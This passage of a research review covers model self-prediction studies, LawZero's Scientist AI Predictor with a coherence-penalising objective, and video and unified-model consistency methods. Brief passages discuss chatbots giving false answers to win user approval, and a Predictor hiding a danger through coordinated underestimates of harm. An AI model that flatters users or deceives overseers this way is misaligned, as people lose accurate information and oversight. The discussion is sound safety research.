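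The GPT-4 result concerns only calibration, so it does not show whether real post-training does this. The best models in Potash's tests were nearly coherent, so post-training does not have to leave a model badly incoherent. But Potash did not test the same models before post-training, so the tests do not show whether post-training made them more or less coherent.

Binder and colleagues caution that a pre-trained model may predict the next token with the right confidence and still be poor at judging, before it answers, whether it knows the answer. That judgment requires the model to report on itself, which pre-training does not directly reward.

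### Training models to predict their own answers

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 models were poor at predicting how they would respond to another prompt. Binder and colleagues tested whether training could fix this. They asked a model to predict some property of the answer it would give to a certain prompt, such as the second character, whether the number was even, or whether the choice favoured wealth. They checked the prediction by giving the model the prompt itself in a separate conversation. The model could not write out any reasoning before predicting.

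Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of prompts held out of training. However, the properties the models had to predict were the same in training and testing. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be tested on the same property with lists of animals.

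The training examples contain facts about the model, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the model had access to information beyond those examples. Binder and colleagues tested this by training a different model on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o's. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

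Each model therefore seems to use something about itself that the examples don't contain. Two further results support this. The training examples gave only the model's most likely answer, but the trained models also learned roughly how likely the alternatives were. On one task, the average error in these estimates fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while a model trained on another's behaviour had an error of 21.3 points. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

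The comparison model may have had a harder task, because it was asked what "you" would answer although the right response described another model. Binder and colleagues doubt that this mattered after tens of thousands of examples. Training may also have made the models' behaviour simpler and therefore easier to predict, which would increase agreement without improving self-knowledge. When they resampled the prompts so that behaviour was about equally varied before and after training, the results held.

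One suggested mechanism is that the model first works out internally what it would say, then identifies the requested property of that answer. For example, if asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "the summits of Mount", it would arrive at "Fuji" and then report "u". This would explain why the models failed on long answers, where they could not beat a simple guess about the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a character in their story.

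The gains also didn't extend far beyond the trained task. In a wider set of self-knowledge tests, training improved performance on one similar test but did not consistently improve performance on the others. When asked whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from the user, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time. The training seems to have connected a model's short answers to its reports about them. A model that fails to predict itself may never have needed that connection, so its failure is weak evidence about how it represents towns or diseases.

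### A training objective that penalises incoherence

LawZero, an AI safety organisation, has proposed building coherence into the main training objective. Its planned system, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that gives probabilities for statements. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the target as an average over every theory that might explain the data, with each theory weighted by how probable the data make it:

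P(answer given question and data) = Σ P(theory given data) × P(answer given question and theory).

This applies the law of total probability again, with theories as the unknown facts. Nobody can list all theories, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate the average over them.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a Predictor that can either return a probability directly or use relevant statements proposed by a second component, the Explainer. For a mathematical conjecture, a statement might be a sketch of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are and what would follow if they were true, then averages the results. The researchers expect the direct answers to be fast but potentially incoherent. According to Potash's summary, the objective penalises inconsistent probabilities among these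 hidden explanations and is lowest only at the correct posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data. A well-trained Predictor would therefore give the same answer both ways.

The careful-source example shows why training needs data as well as the penalty. Training could remove the gap by raising the model's direct answer from 0.65 to 0.78, the value its other answers implied. It could also lower the chance that the source is careful from 0.7 to 0.375, or the chance that a careful source is right from 0.9 to about 0.71. All three changes satisfy the law, so only evidence, such as the source's past record, can favour one of them.

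The training data should also distinguish what a source claimed from whether the claim is true. If a newspaper reports that a factory will close, the dataset should record that the newspaper made this claim on a certain date. Whether the factory will close remains a hypothesis for the Predictor to evaluate. Without this distinction, the Predictor might learn to repeat what people say. Training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, such as a user's approval. This would remove the incentive that the LessWrong commenter blamed for chatbots' false answers.

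A bad prior or too little data would still lead the Predictor to make coherent mistakes. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean that its answers depend on the prior, the type of model and the data, and not on what the answers would bring about. They also argue that coherence makes deception difficult, because a Predictor that hid a danger would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. A fully coordinated set of false answers would pass a consistency test, so their safety argument relies on such sets being very rare and on training not favoring them.

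The paper presents a mathematical framework and a proof that depends on assumptions about training. It lists what the step that labels claims and facts must do, but gives no finished algorithm for it. Any benefit from the objective may also be hard to show, because Potash's best models did so well without it.

### Copying structure from another model

Video researchers have tried to supply missing structure by feature matching. A separate network, already trained to interpret images or video, processes a training clip. The generator processes a noisy version of the same clip, and training pushes its internal features towards those of the other network. REPA, an early method, maximises the cosine similarity between the two sets of features for each patch of an image. The other network isn't needed after training.

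Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *VideoREPA*, found that REPA damaged CogVideoX when they used it to fine-tune the already trained generator. They argue that the two networks organise their features differently, so forcing one set to match the other disrupts what the generator has learned. VideoREPA instead trains the generator to match the other network's pattern of similarities between patch features, both within a frame and across frames. If the other network's features for a ball in one frame are similar to its features for the same ball five frames later, the generator's should be too, but the generator can use different numbers to represent the ball.

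This raised CogVideoX's score for physical common sense on VideoPhy to 40.1. Zhang and colleagues report a 24.1% improvement over the original model, which implies a starting score of about 32. They attribute the gain to closing a gap in understanding. CogVideoX with 2 billion parameters had done much worse than VideoMAEv2, a video encoder with 86 million, on a test of predicting contact between objects.

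They credit generators with some capacity for physics and don't claim that CogVideoX had none. Probes have since recovered gravity and speed accurately from a later version of it. Both findings can be true because measuring a ball's motion is a different task from predicting whether it will hit something. Punzo and colleagues' results also show that comparisons between generators and encoders depend heavily on the kind of probe.

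VideoREPA's gain on VideoPhy doesn't show whether CogVideoX lacked the information. Li and colleagues raised another generator's score on the same benchmark by a similar amount without training or external features, so VideoREPA may have worked partly by helping CogVideoX use information it already had.

In *Geometry Forcing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small video generator's features contain information about three-dimensional shape. They froze the generator and trained another network to turn its features into depth maps, but this did not produce meaningful geometry. They then trained the generator to match its features to those of VGGT, a network that estimates depth and camera positions from pictures. One part of the training matches the direction of VGGT's features, and another helps recover their size. Training the generator instead to copy both at once, by minimising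 the squared difference, made its videos far worse.

After feature matching, depth could be read from the generator. This was almost guaranteed, because training had pushed its features towards ones from which VGGT computes depth, so the videos themselves are better evidence. The table compares methods on 256-frame videos of real-estate interiors. FVD measures how far the statistics of generated videos are from those of real ones, and revisit error measures how much the view has changed after a full turn of the camera. Lower is better for both. The last two columns show people's ratings of the videos from 1 to 5.

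| Features matched in training | FVD | Revisit error | Objects stay the same | Camera follows its path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 297 | 2.73 | 3.56 |
| DINOv2, by REPA | 297 | 315 | 3.55 | 3.82 |
| VideoREPA | 455 | 190 | 3.05 | 3.31 |
| VGGT, by Geometry Forcing | 243 | 272 | 4.44 | 4.40 |
| VGGT and DINOv2 | 237 | 236 | not rated | not rated |

More than half of Geometry Forcing's improvement in FVD also appeared with DINOv2, which learned from separate flat images, so much of the gain in realism doesn't depend on geometry. The choice of features mattered more for revisit error, which measures self-consistency more closely. DINOv2 alone increased this error, while VGGT reduced it by 8%. This fits the idea that the generator lacked geometric information, but a failed attempt to read depth from one small generator is weak evidence about larger ones.

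VideoREPA's result in this comparison is close to an example of consistency improving while accuracy falls. It had by far the lowest revisit error, but its videos were the least like real footage, and viewers thought its camera followed the requested path least well. A camera that turns less than it should can more easily end on a similar view, so part of the low error may have the same cause as the high scores of slow videos in revisit tests. Wu and colleagues ran this comparison on their own task, and it doesn't contradict VideoREPA's gains on VideoPhy.

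### Learning from preferred videos

Preference training doesn't copy another model's features. It shows the generator two videos for the same prompt and trains it towards the one that people rated higher. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PhyWorld*, first fine-tuned the generator Wan2.2 to continue existing videos, then trained it on 1,000 such pairs. For each pair, they calculated

Δ = (E(loser) − E(winner)) − (E₀(loser) − E₀(winner)),

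where E is the current model's error when it predicts the noise in a video, and E₀ is the error of the model at the start of this stage. Training minimises −log σ(100Δ), where σ is the function that truth probes use to turn a score into a probability. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the preferred video relative to the rejected one.

PhyWorld scored 3.09 out of 5 on the team's physics benchmark, compared with 2.99 for Wan2.2, the model it was trained from. The next best model, Cosmos-14B, scored 2.80, so most of PhyWorld's lead over Cosmos-14B came from the choice of starting model. PhyWorld's gain over Wan2.2 varied across kinds of physics.

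| Kind of physics | Training pairs | Original Wan2.2 | PhyWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid bodies | 749 | 2.79 | 2.84 |
| Fluids | 168 | 3.03 | 3.04 |
| Shadows and reflections | 68 | 3.36 | 3.57 |

Solid bodies made up three-quarters of the training pairs, but performance on them improved by only 0.05, while performance on shadows and reflections improved by 0.21 with far fewer pairs. If the model had been learning physical laws from the pairs, solid bodies would probably have improved more. The pairs reflected general ratings of how well a video matched its prompt, how plausible its motion was, and whether objects persisted, so training may mostly have improved those broader qualities.

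The benchmark has 250 prompts, and 208 of them were also in the pool that supplied the training pairs. The model that scored the videos was trained on the same human ratings used to build those pairs. Both overlaps favour PhyWorld over its rivals. Zhao and colleagues kept the other 42 prompts out of training, but the scores above cover all 250.

Even a large gain wouldn't have shown that Wan2.2 had learned the physics before this training. The rated videos came from eight generators, so a preferred video could contain a bounce or reflection that Wan2.2 could not have produced. A cleaner test would train only on pairs of videos that Wan2.2 had generated and check for improvement on kinds of events left out of training.

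### Bringing words and pictures together

*UniGame* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains models that both describe and draw pictures by using one ability to find faults in the other. A small added network learns to alter the model's internal version of a picture slightly so that the model answers a question about the picture wrongly, while the model learns to answer correctly despite the changes. The model draws each altered version, and a separate network called CLIP filters out drawings whose meaning has changed too much. Training reuses the hardest remaining drawings.

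Su and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They measured consistency with a weighted average of two benchmarks, UnifiedBench and WISE. In UnifiedBench, the model describes a picture and draws a new one from its description, and other networks compare the two pictures. WISE tests whether drawings fit prompts that require knowledge of the world. The last column shows accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures.

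| Version of Janus-Pro | UnifiedBench | WISE | Consistency score | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.77 | 0.35 | 63.66 | 78.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.20 | 0.37 | 64.72 | 79.5% |
| UniGame | 85.20 | 0.43 | 68.32 | 83.4% |

About two-thirds of the rise in the consistency score came from WISE, which rates drawings on their fit with outside knowledge, their realism and their beauty. WISE therefore measures accuracy and quality more than agreement between the model's two abilities. UnifiedBench is closer to a consistency test, and UniGame raised the score on it by 2.4 points.

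UniGame trained the model on questions with correct answers, which added facts. But ordinary fine-tuning helped much less, which suggests that the model's own difficult drawings mattered. The CLIP filter also brought in some outside knowledge, but UniGame kept about half of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on VQAv2 when it used the drawings without the filter or the store of hard examples.

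Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LatentUMM*, diagnose an alignment failure. They think unified models already have a shared internal space for words and pictures, but that the paths into and out of it are not coordinated. Their method has the model draw a picture from a point in this space, encodes the picture back into the space, and penalises the distance between the original point and the new one. It also adds small random changes to the starting point and trains the model to prefer the versions that the round trip changes least.

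The gains in consistency were small. For Bagel, the open model with uneven results on GapEval, the UnifiedBench score rose from 0.835 to 0.840, and the score on RealUnify, another test of combined abilities, rose from 38.8% to 39.8%. Accuracy did not fall. But when Luo and colleagues also trained Bagel with UniGame, its score on MM-Vet, a test of understanding pictures, dropped from 65.9 to 60.7. Its scores on the other understanding tests stayed level or rose slightly. They give no consistency score for that version, so it isn't clear whether Bagel became more consistent.

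LatentUMM's gains in understanding also come partly from how the model answers. The main results use a decoding method called self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several answers. With one answer per question, the trained Bagel scored 51.9 on MMMU, a set of exam questions with pictures, and 65.8 on MM-Vet. The original Bagel scored 51.9 and 65.9. If those original scores also came from single answers, the vote accounts for the whole gain on both tests.

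The results give only mixed support to the diagnosis. LatentUMM re-encodes the drawings with an outside model, by default one of Google's Gemini embedding models. If Bagel's own space were good enough and only the paths were at fault, aligning the paths within that space should have produced most of the benefit. Doing so raised the score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, from 71.3 to 71.7, compared with 73.6 when the outside model supplied the space. Luo and colleagues conclude that Bagel's original space is not well enough structured, which is closer to describing a representation failure than their opening diagnosis was.
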